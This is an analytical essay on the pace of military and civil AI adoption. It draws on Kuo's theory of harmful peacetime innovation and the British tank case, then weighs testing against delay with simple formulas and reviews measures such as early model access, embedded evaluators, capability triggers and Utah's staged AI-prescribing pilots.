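Kuo starts with the gap between what a government asks of a service and the money and people it provides. In what Kuo calls an undermatch, commitments grow or resources shrink, but not both, and officers usually have time to try out new ideas and keep what already works. He expects more trouble from a "wicked mismatch", in which commitments grow while resources shrink. Either giving up some commitments or spending more would hurt the government politically, so a proposal to do more with less is attractive.

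Officers who fear their service can no longer do its job then become receptive to radical plans. They read poor test results generously and dismiss the critics who would normally make the reformers prove their case. To pay for the new capability, the service cuts older ones before it has good evidence that it can do without them. When war comes, the new capability performs worse than expected and the older skills have decayed. Kuo also looks for whether the force later returns to its earlier methods under fire, as a sign of harm.

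The theory covers major changes that a whole service makes in peacetime. It does not predict that every innovation under an undermatch will succeed.

### Two armies and their tanks

After the First World War, Britain had to police an empire that covered a quarter of the world's land, and it had promised to help guarantee the borders of France, Belgium and Germany. Yet within about two years of the armistice, its army had shrunk from 3.5 million men to 350,000. In 1919 the cabinet told the armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years, and it kept the assumption until 1932. The army's budget fell by a quarter between 1922 and 1926.

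The military writers J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart proposed formations made up almost entirely of tanks. These would drive around the enemy's front line and attack the headquarters and supplies behind it, with little help from infantry or artillery. Fuller claimed that one such division would be worth at least four existing ones in a major war.

The British army's exercises gave it reasons to doubt mechanised forces. In 1927 an experimental mechanised force failed to take a hill because an infantry division marched overnight and got there first. The next year the same division, with reinforcements, held the tanks to a stalemate. In 1934 defenders used mines and anti-tank guns to cut off a larger mechanised force, and the Royal Tank Corps blamed the force's commander. Liddell Hart complained that umpires overrated anti-tank guns, because in exercises a cheap flag could stand in for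 an expensive weapon. The evidence was thin in any case, since one experimental tank could cost more than the army's whole yearly budget for tank experiments. The last armoured division the army designed before the Second World War had one infantry battalion, while four later became standard.

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks. But the army had a narrower task than the British army and expected to rearm. During the 1920s its leaders considered two radical plans: a small elite force that would strike before the enemy mobilised, and a guerrilla war against invaders. They rejected both, the second after it failed in exercises. They then added tanks to their 1918 infantry and artillery methods and trained all three to fight together.

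### What happened in the desert

The two armies met in North Africa between February 1941 and November 1942. The British began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery, and open desert seemed ideal for fast tanks. But in May and June 1941 they failed twice to relieve the besieged port of Tobruk. They relieved it at the end of the year but lost many tanks, and the port fell the following June.

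German commanders lured British tanks towards hidden anti-tank guns. Artillery could have silenced those guns, but British armoured divisions left most of their artillery and infantry in the rear and had not learned to fight alongside them. British infantry had come to depend on tanks for protection, so British commanders scattered tanks to guard them.

British results improved from July 1942, as the army returned to older methods. It concentrated its artillery fire and gave the infantry more anti-tank guns. Before the Second Battle of El Alamein that October, infantry, gunners and tank crews rehearsed together for almost two months. The opening bombardment destroyed up to half of the enemy's anti-tank guns. General Montgomery had predicted a battle of 10 to 12 days with 13,000 casualties, and it lasted 12 days with 13,110 casualties.

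### Could something else explain the defeats?

Kuo considers several other explanations.

| Explanation | Kuo's answer |
|---|---|
| The British army was too poor to learn how to use tanks | The Germans had less experience with tanks, and by August 1939 Britain was building more of them each month |
| Tanks were a disruptive technology that any army might misuse | Both armies had the same technology |
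| British strategy favoured the navy | That would predict little innovation in the army |
| Regimental tradition and attachment to horses held the army back | Senior officers wanted mechanisation, and most cavalry officers tried to make it succeed |
| Rommel and his troops were better | They were present for most of the British defeats and the later victories, so they cannot explain the improvement |

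His last answer is the least convincing, because other things changed during 1942. Rommel's supply line grew much longer, and before October the British received American Sherman tanks and a new commander, Montgomery. The better results in July are stronger evidence for Kuo because neither had arrived yet, though Rommel's troops were already tired.

Kuo directly tests the theory only on the British army. The German army innovated well without a wicked mismatch, but this doesn't show that the mismatch caused Britain's mistakes. Rosen searched for harmful innovations in the American forces and found no clear case. He may have missed one, the US Army's pentomic division, which left its units weaker.

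### Does the theory fit AI?

Kuo considers his subject especially important now that armed forces are adopting new technologies, according to the Schar School's *When a Military Innovates, Is It Always an Improvement?* (2025). But the Pentagon as a whole is not short of money. Congress gave it about $1 trillion for 2026, the most on record, and President Trump has asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027. Steckler warns that abundant money can also cause haste, because officials under pressure to spend may buy technology that isn't ready. Kuo's theory therefore describes only one way a force can change too fast.

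The Pentagon's main testing office had already lost nearly three-quarters of its staff when the number of AI suppliers on the most secret networks rose from one to eight. If that office had to examine every supplier's models, each remaining tester would have about 31 times as many suppliers to cover as before the staff losses. Other offices test models too, so the actual increase is smaller.

There is less evidence that American forces are giving up older capabilities to pay for AI. Steckler notes that faster targeting in Iran did not change the basic way America fights. The Marine Corps made a clearer trade in a 2020 plan for fewer infantry battalions and more drones and long-range weapons. *Exploring military UAV innovation strategies* (Chen, 2026) presents the plan as a sign of a flexible service. Under Kuo's theory it would be a gamble, though the Marines took it before today's AI models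 existed.

The skill most at risk from AI is probably a headquarters' ability to plan without it. A corps that relies on Maven for work that once took a hundred times as many people could lose that ability within a few years. In December 2025, Wilcox and Pfaff noted in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that the army had not yet changed its doctrine or its other targeting staffs to match that corps. This doctrine lag may have been useful, because it left people in place who could do the work without Maven.

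Old capabilities can stay useful for longer than reformers expect. The strategy scholar Tuck (2023) quotes Ukrainian soldiers who fired an old Maxim machine gun every week because it worked well against massed attacks.

### Operators who trust AI too much or too little

The Pentagon's older AI systems each did one task and stayed fixed after delivery, so testers could check them once. A frontier model does many tasks, and its supplier keeps changing it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon cannot deploy such models within 30 days of release unless it has enough people and equipment to find where each one fails. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Newer models may do much better, but operators still need to know which tasks a given model does badly.

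Suppose a tool correctly identifies 95 of 100 vehicles but only 60 of 100 buildings. An operator who always trusts it will pass on 45 errors, while one who never trusts it will have to check all 200 cases by hand. If testers have warned operators about buildings, the operators can check only those 100 cases. If they catch every mistake there, only the five vehicle errors will remain.

Kane and Chaudhry expect a rushed evaluation to lead to both too much trust in a model and too little. People tend to defer to a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates. But operators who have seen a model fail unpredictably may avoid using it, which would defeat the purpose of the 30-day rule. The June White House memorandum called for reliable and controllable AI, but according to Kane and Chaudhry, it neither made an office responsible for this nor directed any funding to it.

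Their argument is a prediction, and the public evidence on operators is mixed. The warship captain who put off an AI update in 2024 fits the fear that operators will avoid AI. But the Pentagon's AI chief reported that use of Maven surged during the strikes on Iran, so too much trust may be the greater danger there. Nobody has published figures on how often operators accept a wrong recommendation from Maven or reject a correct one.

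### A planning tool that guessed

One AI planning tool did get a realistic trial. In late May 2025, staff at the US Army War College used Scale AI's Donovan in a week-long classified war game. Donovan was advertised as giving troops advanced capabilities when and where they needed them most.

Wilcox and Pfaff report that Donovan could not calculate, so when someone asked how long a movement would take, it guessed from its data. It also reasoned poorly about geography and retained little of its earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. A convoy travelling 240 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour needs eight hours, and a plausible guess of six could leave troops waiting for fuel during a battle.

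The war game exposed these faults before anyone's life depended on the tool, but they remained because the Pentagon programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay for further development. A thorough evaluation within 30 days would not have solved this problem, because the buyers had no way to get the faults fixed. Current models can use software to do calculations, so these weaknesses may have disappeared since.

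Wilcox and Pfaff do not want the army to hold AI back. They point out that armies at first made too little use of tanks and aircraft, tying tanks to the pace of walking infantry and using aircraft mainly to scout. Enthusiasts then promised too much, as Liddell Hart and Fuller did for tanks. The army could repeat the first mistake by using AI only to speed up its existing procedures.

### Can less testing take longer?

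Cutting tests does not always save time. Lockheed won the contract for the American missile-defence system THAAD in 1992 and began testing it in 1995. After years of failed tests, the company told Congress that it had rushed development and had problems with quality control. The first system entered service in 2008, 16 years after the contract. The Switchblade drone reached troops faster, but Steckler reports that its early tests had not prepared it for Russian jamming, and it performed poorly in Ukraine.

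Steckler therefore wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing instead of removing it. He would reserve long evaluations for expensive systems, and recommends investing more in realistic test environments and in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. He also wants clear minimum requirements, because the Pentagon has abolished its slow process for defining what the forces need, and suppliers may now be unsure what to build.

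Abolishing testing would also save only a limited share of development costs. Testing accounts for 21 per cent of the cost for aircraft and 15 per cent for guided weapons, according to a RAND report that Steckler cites.

### What does waiting cost?

Steckler acknowledges that in a war for survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early. If Ukrainian officials had spent a year testing AI guidance for drones, far fewer drones would have reached their targets that year.

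Waiting also delays the work that follows delivery. A force has to rewrite its doctrine, retrain its people and reorganise its supplies before it can use autonomous drones well, and Steckler warns that the next major war may not leave time for that. Peacetime tests cannot find every fault, because testers can only guess how an enemy will respond, so a force that starts using the drones later also learns some lessons later.

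For these reasons, the Pentagon considers slow adoption the larger risk. Its critics partly agree. Kane and Chaudhry write that many of the barriers the Pentagon removed were long overdue for removal, and Steckler wants the department to reward people for taking more risks. They disagree with the Pentagon mainly about whether testing capacity should grow with the pace of adoption.

The harm from delay also depends on how long an advantage lasts. The naval scholar Matthew Tattar argues that enemies copy or counter new technology so quickly that the benefit of having it first soon disappears, according to The Signal (2025). That suggests a short delay will seldom decide a war. Chen also expects advantages to fade fast, but concludes that a force must keep improving faster than its enemy can adapt. Both can be right, because a single delay does much less harm than a delay before every update.

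### Did faster targeting in Iran bring results?

The strikes on Iran don't clearly show the value of speed, because their results are disputed. Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace of the first day was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In April 2026 the White House declared that the operation had crushed the Iranian threat, but Steckler writes that the bombing struggled to produce good strategic or even operational results. He compares it to Vietnam, where American forces flew hundreds of thousands of attack missions without winning the war.

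These judgements concern different questions. A campaign can destroy thousands of military targets and still fail to change what an enemy government does. A poor strategic outcome also doesn't show that AI made things worse, since slower targeting might have led to the same outcome or a worse one. To judge what Maven contributed, analysts would need to know which targets the military would have missed or struck too late without it, and whether those targets mattered, neither of which can be determined from the number of strikes.

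A single error in target selection can also do great harm. An American airstrike on a school in the town of Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers. The military opened a formal investigation, and the American commander in the region insisted that his forces followed the law of armed conflict. Steckler does not attribute the strike to AI, so it is not evidence that the Pentagon adopted AI too fast.

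### A model of the trade-off

A simple formula can put the costs of haste and delay together:

C(*d*) = *a* × *d* + *b* × e^(−*d*/τ)

Here *C* is the total cost, and *d* is the delay in weeks before a force starts using a system. Each week of waiting costs *a*, and the system's errors will cost *b* if nobody examines it. The time τ measures how fast review finds those errors. After τ weeks, review has removed about 63 per cent of their cost.

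One more week of waiting is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than it causes. The two are equal when *a* = (*b*/τ) × e^(−*d*/τ), so the best delay is

*d** = τ × ln(*b*/(*a*τ))

This holds when *b* is greater than *a*τ. Otherwise the force should use the system at once. The numbers below are invented, and the last column gives the loss from a 30-day delay (about 4.3 weeks).

| Situation | *a* | *b* | τ | Best delay (weeks) | Lowest cost | Cost at 30 days |
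|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 20 | 4 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Waiting costs twice as much | 2 | 20 | 4 | 3.7 | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| Review takes four times as long | 1 | 20 | 16 | 3.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| Errors cost five times as much | 1 | 100 | 4 | 12.9 | 16.9 | 38.5 |
| Errors cost little | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.3 |

In the starting case, a 30-day limit does only slightly more harm than the best delay. Slower review does much more. If review takes four times as long, the lowest possible harm almost doubles, yet the best delay becomes shorter because reviewers find so few errors in each week of waiting. An organisation that cuts its testing staff can therefore make changing quickly look sensible while leaving itself worse off.

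The last two rows show why a single deadline for every use works poorly. Thirty days is too long for a tool that drafts routine memos and much too short for one whose mistakes could kill people. The dispute over Iran also matters, because if faster targeting brings little strategic benefit, *a* is small and the Pentagon can wait longer.

The formula assumes that enough review would find every error, but some errors appear only in use. It leaves out the risk that the enemy may catch up during the delay and the option of starting a small trial while testing continues. It also doesn't account for new models. If a better one appears every seven or eight weeks, a force that waits 6.4 weeks before adopting each one will have the best model for only about a week.

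Finally, the formula treats *b* as fixed, while Kuo's theory implies that a force can raise it. As long as people can do the work in the old way, they can switch off a faulty system and carry on. If the force has dismissed or retrained them, the same fault will do much more harm.

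## What shortens the lag?

Some delay improves safety because reviewers use the time to find errors. But nobody learns anything while an assessment sits unread or a finished draft waits for a signature, so an organisation can cut that time without checking less. Governments, armed forces and AI companies have tried several ways to do this, and other ideas are still only proposals.

### Early access for defenders

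Early access to a new model lets defenders find out what it can do before attackers can use it. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which the first group had mostly lacked. If open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, as AISI had measured, the first partners had that long to prepare and the June group had two to five months.

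By June, the early partners had used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, and many partners were using the model to write fixes and check new code before release. But Glasswing's backlog shows that finding flaws early does not ensure they get fixed.

The other weakness is limited coverage. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools, and its 200 partners are at most 0.1% of that number. The company chose partners whose software many others depend on, and it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. A small hospital therefore benefits when its suppliers fix their products, but its own staff gain no experience with the AI model and so have no particular reason to reconsider which threats they plan for.

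### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Until recently, outside testers often saw only a finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place it uses a model, and testers cannot learn that from the model alone. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, so it has a stake in the argument.

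In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

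Results appeared three weeks after the announcement. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders would have struggled to establish this from released models. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other developers. A ministry therefore cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

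A month before the announcement, SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and held no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The lack of authority matters less for recognition, which requires only that somebody outside the company finds out. Closeness is a more serious problem, because a friendly evaluator may read ambiguous evidence generously.

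Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled system for funding them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years.

### Forecasts

A good forecast lets drafters start before a capability exists. But forecasts of AI progress have often underestimated its speed, as AISI's first estimate for cyber tasks did. A security team that relied on that estimate to prepare rules for tasks four times as long would have finished more than six months late, though still earlier than a team that waited for the capability to appear.

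Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By 1 December, OpenAI had two such models that could break into a much harder network than the one Mythos Preview had broken into. The prediction is still open because OpenAI is only one company, but a hospital that began rewriting its threat model in June would have made good use of the warning.

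### Wargames with AI on the staff

A wargame can show how a tool changes a staff's work before lives depend on it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025, a few weeks after the game that exposed Donovan's poor arithmetic. Donovan was then running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

In the first, on 1 July, army strategists wrote American policy for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's initial one. But neither they nor Donovan considered Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention.

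On 18 July a team played a game about the Pacific. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers discouraged the players from using Donovan at the start. Once they had permission, the players immediately asked it for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team took half an hour to notice. Even then one player objected, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

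Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent because the model left out Taiwan. One omission is weak support for such a general claim, especially since the human players missed Taiwan too. The Pacific game is more useful because it suggests that staff should think through a problem before they ask the model, a rule that a headquarters could adopt and test. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models may make different mistakes.

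Jensen and Strohmeyer are more optimistic in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*. They compared three designs for a smaller headquarters supported by AI agents and preferred the "Adaptive" one, in which people and agents keep correcting one another's work. According to an account from American University (2025), such a staff would have to handle a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, missile strikes on it and a landing. The researchers reported that small, fast staffs produced better options sooner than large traditional ones. The Pentagon's AI office funded the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells Donovan.

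Jensen and Strohmeyer want the Pentagon to move to smaller staffs now, while Wilcox and Metcalf think that agents are not yet reliable enough to justify it. Scale AI has proposed settling such questions by comparing staffs that have agents with staffs that do not in every major wargame that uses AI.

That would take many games. Suppose staffs produce a workable plan in 40 per cent of games without AI and 60 per cent with it. Researchers would need about 97 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. No war college can play that many week-long games. Faster games may be possible, since Small Wars Journal reports that the Air Force used AI to cut the time it took to judge the results of moves from hours to minutes. But an AI umpire might overlook the same faults as the AI the staff used.

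### Triggers agreed in advance

Leaders often spend months arguing about whether a new capability requires a new rule. They can have the argument early by agreeing on a trigger, a measured result that commits them to a particular action. BOD 26-04 does this for individual software flaws, since four yes-or-no answers set the deadline. A trigger for AI capability has to go off early enough to leave time for the response, and it has to allow for errors in the test:

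trigger = danger level − (*v* × *L*) − (*k* × *σ*)

Here *v* is the speed of progress, *L* is the time the organisation needs to respond, *σ* is the typical error of the test and *k* is the degree of caution. Suppose a company's rules become unsafe when models reach 180 on Epoch AI's index. Models gain 14 points a year, the company needs six months to respond, and the test is typically wrong by 3 points. Models will gain 7 points while the company responds. Setting *k* at 1.65, which limits the chance of a late alarm to about 5 per cent, adds a margin of about 5 points for test error. The company should therefore act when models reach 168, about ten months before they reach 180.

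A jump the size of Fable 5.2's would use up half that 12-point margin. A company that needs 18 months to respond would have to act at 154, almost two years ahead, when its managers would find the danger much harder to believe.

Anthropic has a threshold of this kind, meant to give early warning that its models may be speeding up AI research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's public disagreement is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It also shows that a threshold settles little when the company that would have to act on it also interprets the measurement.

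METR's outside check also came late, on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. An earlier review by METR (2026) appeared in May and covered a risk report from February. If record-setting models keep arriving every seven or eight weeks, as they have recently, two more could come out before outsiders say whether the first one set off the alarm.

### Authority delegated before it is needed

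A trigger does little to shorten the lag if the person monitoring it must ask for permission to act. CISA avoided that problem in spring 2026 because its existing powers let it set three-day deadlines weeks before it had a new rule. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board has broader powers, and can waive some of the tests that would show whether moving faster was safe.

Utah delegated authority more narrowly. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for a set period for a company that wants to test an AI product. The head of the agency responsible for those rules must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Changing a rule for everyone still requires legislation or agency rulemaking, so the arrangement lets trials start sooner without speeding up the broader reform.

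Fast decisions can leave out people who ought to have a say. In January 2026 Utah let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that nobody had consulted the board and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if no doctor reassessed them.

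The state refused the next day. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, and a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The reply also invited the board to examine the pilot's data and comment on future proposals. Members of the licensing board took part in preparing Utah's next prescribing pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

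### Shorter rules, revised one at a time

An organisation can keep its most important rules up to date by revising its manual in parts. The slow organisation described earlier spends 18 months drafting a new edition every three years, so its rules are 36 months old on average. Suppose its manual has twelve chapters and the same staff could instead revise four a year, spending three months on each.

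They revise the two chapters most affected by AI every year. That leaves two revisions a year for the other ten chapters, so each of those is revised every five years. By the earlier formula (drafting time plus half the interval between revisions), the two urgent chapters are nine months old on average and the rest are 33 months old. This makes every chapter more current than before without requiring more drafters.

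The calculation holds only if senior officers approve a chapter much faster than a whole book, which they may not do. Chapters revised at different times can also contradict one another, and troops who have to relearn a page every month may stop reading. Wilcox and Metcalf would instead reduce the need for revision by relying on a few lasting principles, because they consider step-by-step rules and checklists unhelpful while AI changes so fast. A principle such as "think before asking the model" will still apply after many models have been replaced, but an auditor will find it harder to check whether anyone followed it.

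Expiry dates make revision harder to put off. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), between the Utah office and the company Nolla Health, limits the exemption for an acne pilot to twelve months from launch. Before then, the parties can amend the safety plan if all of them sign. If nobody acts, the exemption ends and the ordinary rules return, whereas an ordinary manual would stay in force. Ending by default is safe for an exemption, but an expiry date on a safety rule could do harm because it might leave people with no rule at all.

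### Manuals drafted with AI

The US Army announced in February 2026 that its doctrine writers at Fort Leavenworth were using generative AI. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes a plan to train every writer, place one expert in each division of the office, add the subject to the course for new writers and build a special tool. The changes so far are small. One tool searches hundreds of texts for historical examples, a task that could once take days. One writer asked AI for ideas, received three paragraphs and kept one sentence.

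The software's most promising use is reading reports. A writer can give it 10 to 30 reports, ask what they have in common, and then search existing manuals for ideas that fit the pattern, according to Task & Purpose's *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*. The army also receives weekly briefings from specialists who follow the war in Ukraine, and adds written versions to the databases that the software searches. This could speed up recognition as well as writing, if somebody acts on what the software finds.

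Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, one of the writers, told Task & Purpose that he now works much faster, but the army has not published a measurement of the time saved. The saving may also be modest for a whole manual. If an 18-month project consists of six months of writing and twelve of comment and approval, halving the writing time saves three months. In the slow organisation, that would lower the average age of the rules from 36 months to 33, a much smaller reduction than revising the urgent chapters first would bring.

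Checking uses up some of the gain. Richard Creed, who directs the office, requires people to review every line a model produces. McMahan's most common problem is invented sources, such as a 1994 journal article attributed to a colonel who had written no such article. In another case, the software based a doctrine test question on an outdated manual, and Stenson reports that the error was caught only because the person preparing the test was an expert. A less experienced writer could have put old doctrine back into circulation. Secrecy also limits how the tools can be used. DefenseScoop's *Army says it's using AI to help produce doctrine* notes that the military's senior authority on bomb disposal had warned technicians not to load closely guarded technical material into AI models.

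### Permission in stages

Organisations often treat permission as a single decision, so they have to build all their capacity for oversight before they have any experience. With staged authorisation, a few people start using the system under close supervision, and the supervision loosens as evidence accumulates. Nolla's three-stage pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, lets AI prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages.

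| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two of them independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician | None given |

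To move on, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious harm to any patient and written approval from the state. It can reach the third stage on 28 December at the earliest.

The first stage is a fair test of whether the AI usually agrees with doctors. If the true rate of agreement were only 90 per cent, the AI would have about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 95 out of 100 by luck. But the pilot is a weak test for rare harm. If the treatment seriously injured one patient in 1,000, a pilot with 500 patients would have a 61 per cent chance of including no such injury. According to KSL, Nolla had tested its system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That testing helps detect wrong prescriptions, but not injuries that appear only after treatment. Starting with acne creams is therefore sensible, because they should very rarely cause serious injuries.

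Reviewing only a sample also takes longer to catch uncommon mistakes. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and one contains an error that neither the patient nor the software notices, a 10 per cent sample will take ten months on average to include such a case. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that in pilots of this kind human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Reducing review is also how staged authorisation saves doctors' time, so the dispute is about how much evidence is needed before that happens.

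Utah has set different standards for different companies. Legion must reach more than 98 per cent agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97 per cent, which would meet Nolla's standard but neither of Legion's.

Doctronic's pilot has the longest record. After about three months, it was still in the first phase and had no reported serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself analyzed cases where the AI and doctors disagreed and rated the risk minor to moderate at worst. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. From January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, about a quarter, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?*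 (2026).

Progress through the stages depends on the number of requests. Doctronic's doctors have to approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines. If patients had spread their requests evenly over ten groups, each group would have had about 232 after nine months, and none would have left the first phase. Staging lets a service start quickly, but the later stages can take a long time to reach when few people use it.

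### Changes approved before anyone makes them

AI products keep changing after approval, so even a regulator that approves a product quickly can delay its updates. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

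Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows retraining on images from new scanners if the software still detects at least 90 per cent of the strokes in a fixed test set. A retrained version that detects 92 per cent can go to hospitals at once, but a version that also looks for tumours needs a new application. The FDA aims to review the most common type of device application in 90 days. Without a plan, a company that retrained its software every three months would always have an update under review.

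Such plans work well for steady improvement but poorly for capability jumps, because the manufacturer can only describe changes it foresees.

### Engineers in the unit, and lessons between units

Even a good rule changes little if people do not see how it applies to their work. In *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, Sweeney (2025) proposes placing AI engineers in ordinary squadrons, where they can watch what people do and build tools for it. His example is a refuelling problem in which four fighters are guarding an important aircraft, two must always stay with it, and the tanker moves without warning. The task is to work out the fuel level at which the first pair must leave.

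Suppose the tanker is 15 minutes away and refuelling a pair of aircraft takes ten minutes. The first pair is gone for 40 minutes, and the second pair then needs 15 minutes to reach the tanker, so it must have at least 55 minutes of fuel when the first pair leaves. If the tanker moves ten minutes further away, the first trip takes 60 minutes and the second pair needs 85 minutes of fuel. A busy pilot who allowed for only ten extra minutes would run out of fuel. Software can do this calculation instantly, but an engineer who has never sat with the crews might not know that they need it.

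Sweeney would have the same engineers look for ways in which crews misuse their tools, and would try new tools first where mistakes would do little harm, not on an ocean crossing. His squadron engineer is imaginary, so the paper proposes the idea without testing it. Real evidence comes from Ukraine, where developers work near the units that use their software, though under the pressure of war. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes two peacetime examples. The US Air Force's AFWERX programme places engineers with units, and the Royal Navy gives small teams of junior sailors their own budgets to solve problems with commercial AI. The essay calls this a proven model but gives no figures for what the teams achieved.

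Solutions found in one unit then have to reach the others. If one unit knows a technique, and every unit that knows it teaches one other unit each week, more than 100 units will know it after seven weeks. But if each unit correctly passes on only 95 per cent of what it learned, the units at the end of the longest chain will have about 70 per cent of it right. Peers can spread a lesson faster than a headquarters can publish it, but somebody still has to check what the last units were taught. Sweeney proposes a career field for AI engineers, who would share solutions with one another, under a senior leader who stays for six to ten years.

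### Recovering from surprise

Meir Finkel, an Israeli officer and military historian, argued in *On Flexibility* (2011) that armies should not rely on predicting the next technological surprise. They should prepare to recover from it. He describes four kinds of flexibility that help:

- Doctrine that covers more than one way of fighting, and officers who are free to question it.
- A varied mix of units, and equipment that troops can adapt to new uses.
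- Commanders who can change their minds and act without waiting for orders.
- A system for learning lessons and spreading them quickly.

One of his cases is the German response to "Window", strips of metal foil that British bombers dropped to confuse radar. German controllers used radar to guide each night fighter towards a single bomber inside a fixed zone. On the night of 24 July 1943, over Hamburg, the foil filled their screens with false echoes. The British lost only 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5 per cent.

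The Germans had already begun developing an alternative. Major Hajo Herrmann had been testing single-seat fighters whose pilots looked for bombers by eye above the target, in the light of searchlights and fires. The air force quickly expanded his unit. Controllers also stopped directing fighters one by one and instead broadcast a running commentary on where the bombers were heading. Thirty days after Hamburg, the British lost 56 of 727 aircraft over Berlin, or 7.7 per cent. The flight to Berlin was longer and more dangerous, so comparing the losses with those at Hamburg exaggerates the German recovery, but the foil had clearly not left Germany defenceless.

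German engineers had tested similar strips before Hamburg, but their superiors restricted the work for fear that the British would learn of it, so the knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. Earlier recognition would have helped, but the air force recovered without it because it had spare fighters, an officer with an unorthodox idea and commanders willing to expand it. The improvisation also led to losses, as many of the single-seat fighters crashed in bad weather the following winter.

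Finkel's approach fits Kuo's warning about giving up old capabilities too soon. A headquarters whose staff can still plan without AI has a varied mix in Finkel's sense. But spare people and duplicate methods look like waste until something goes wrong. The theory is also hard to test against historical cases, because a force that recovered quickly will seem flexible in hindsight.

### The measures compared

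| Measure | Stage it shortens | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Recognise | Tried with about 200 organisations; the first 50 or so found over 10,000 serious flaws | Most defenders are left out, and fixes lag behind findings |
| Embedded evaluators | Recognise | Tried; METR published results three weeks after Anthropic announced its access | The company can remove the evidence |
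| Forecasts | Recognise | Tried; AISI's estimate changed sharply in three months | Rules arrive late when progress speeds up |
| Wargames | Recognise | Tried in a few games, without controlled comparisons | Lessons come from models that are already old |
| Advance triggers | Decide | Tried; METR doubted Anthropic's reading of its own threshold | The company that must act also judges the result |
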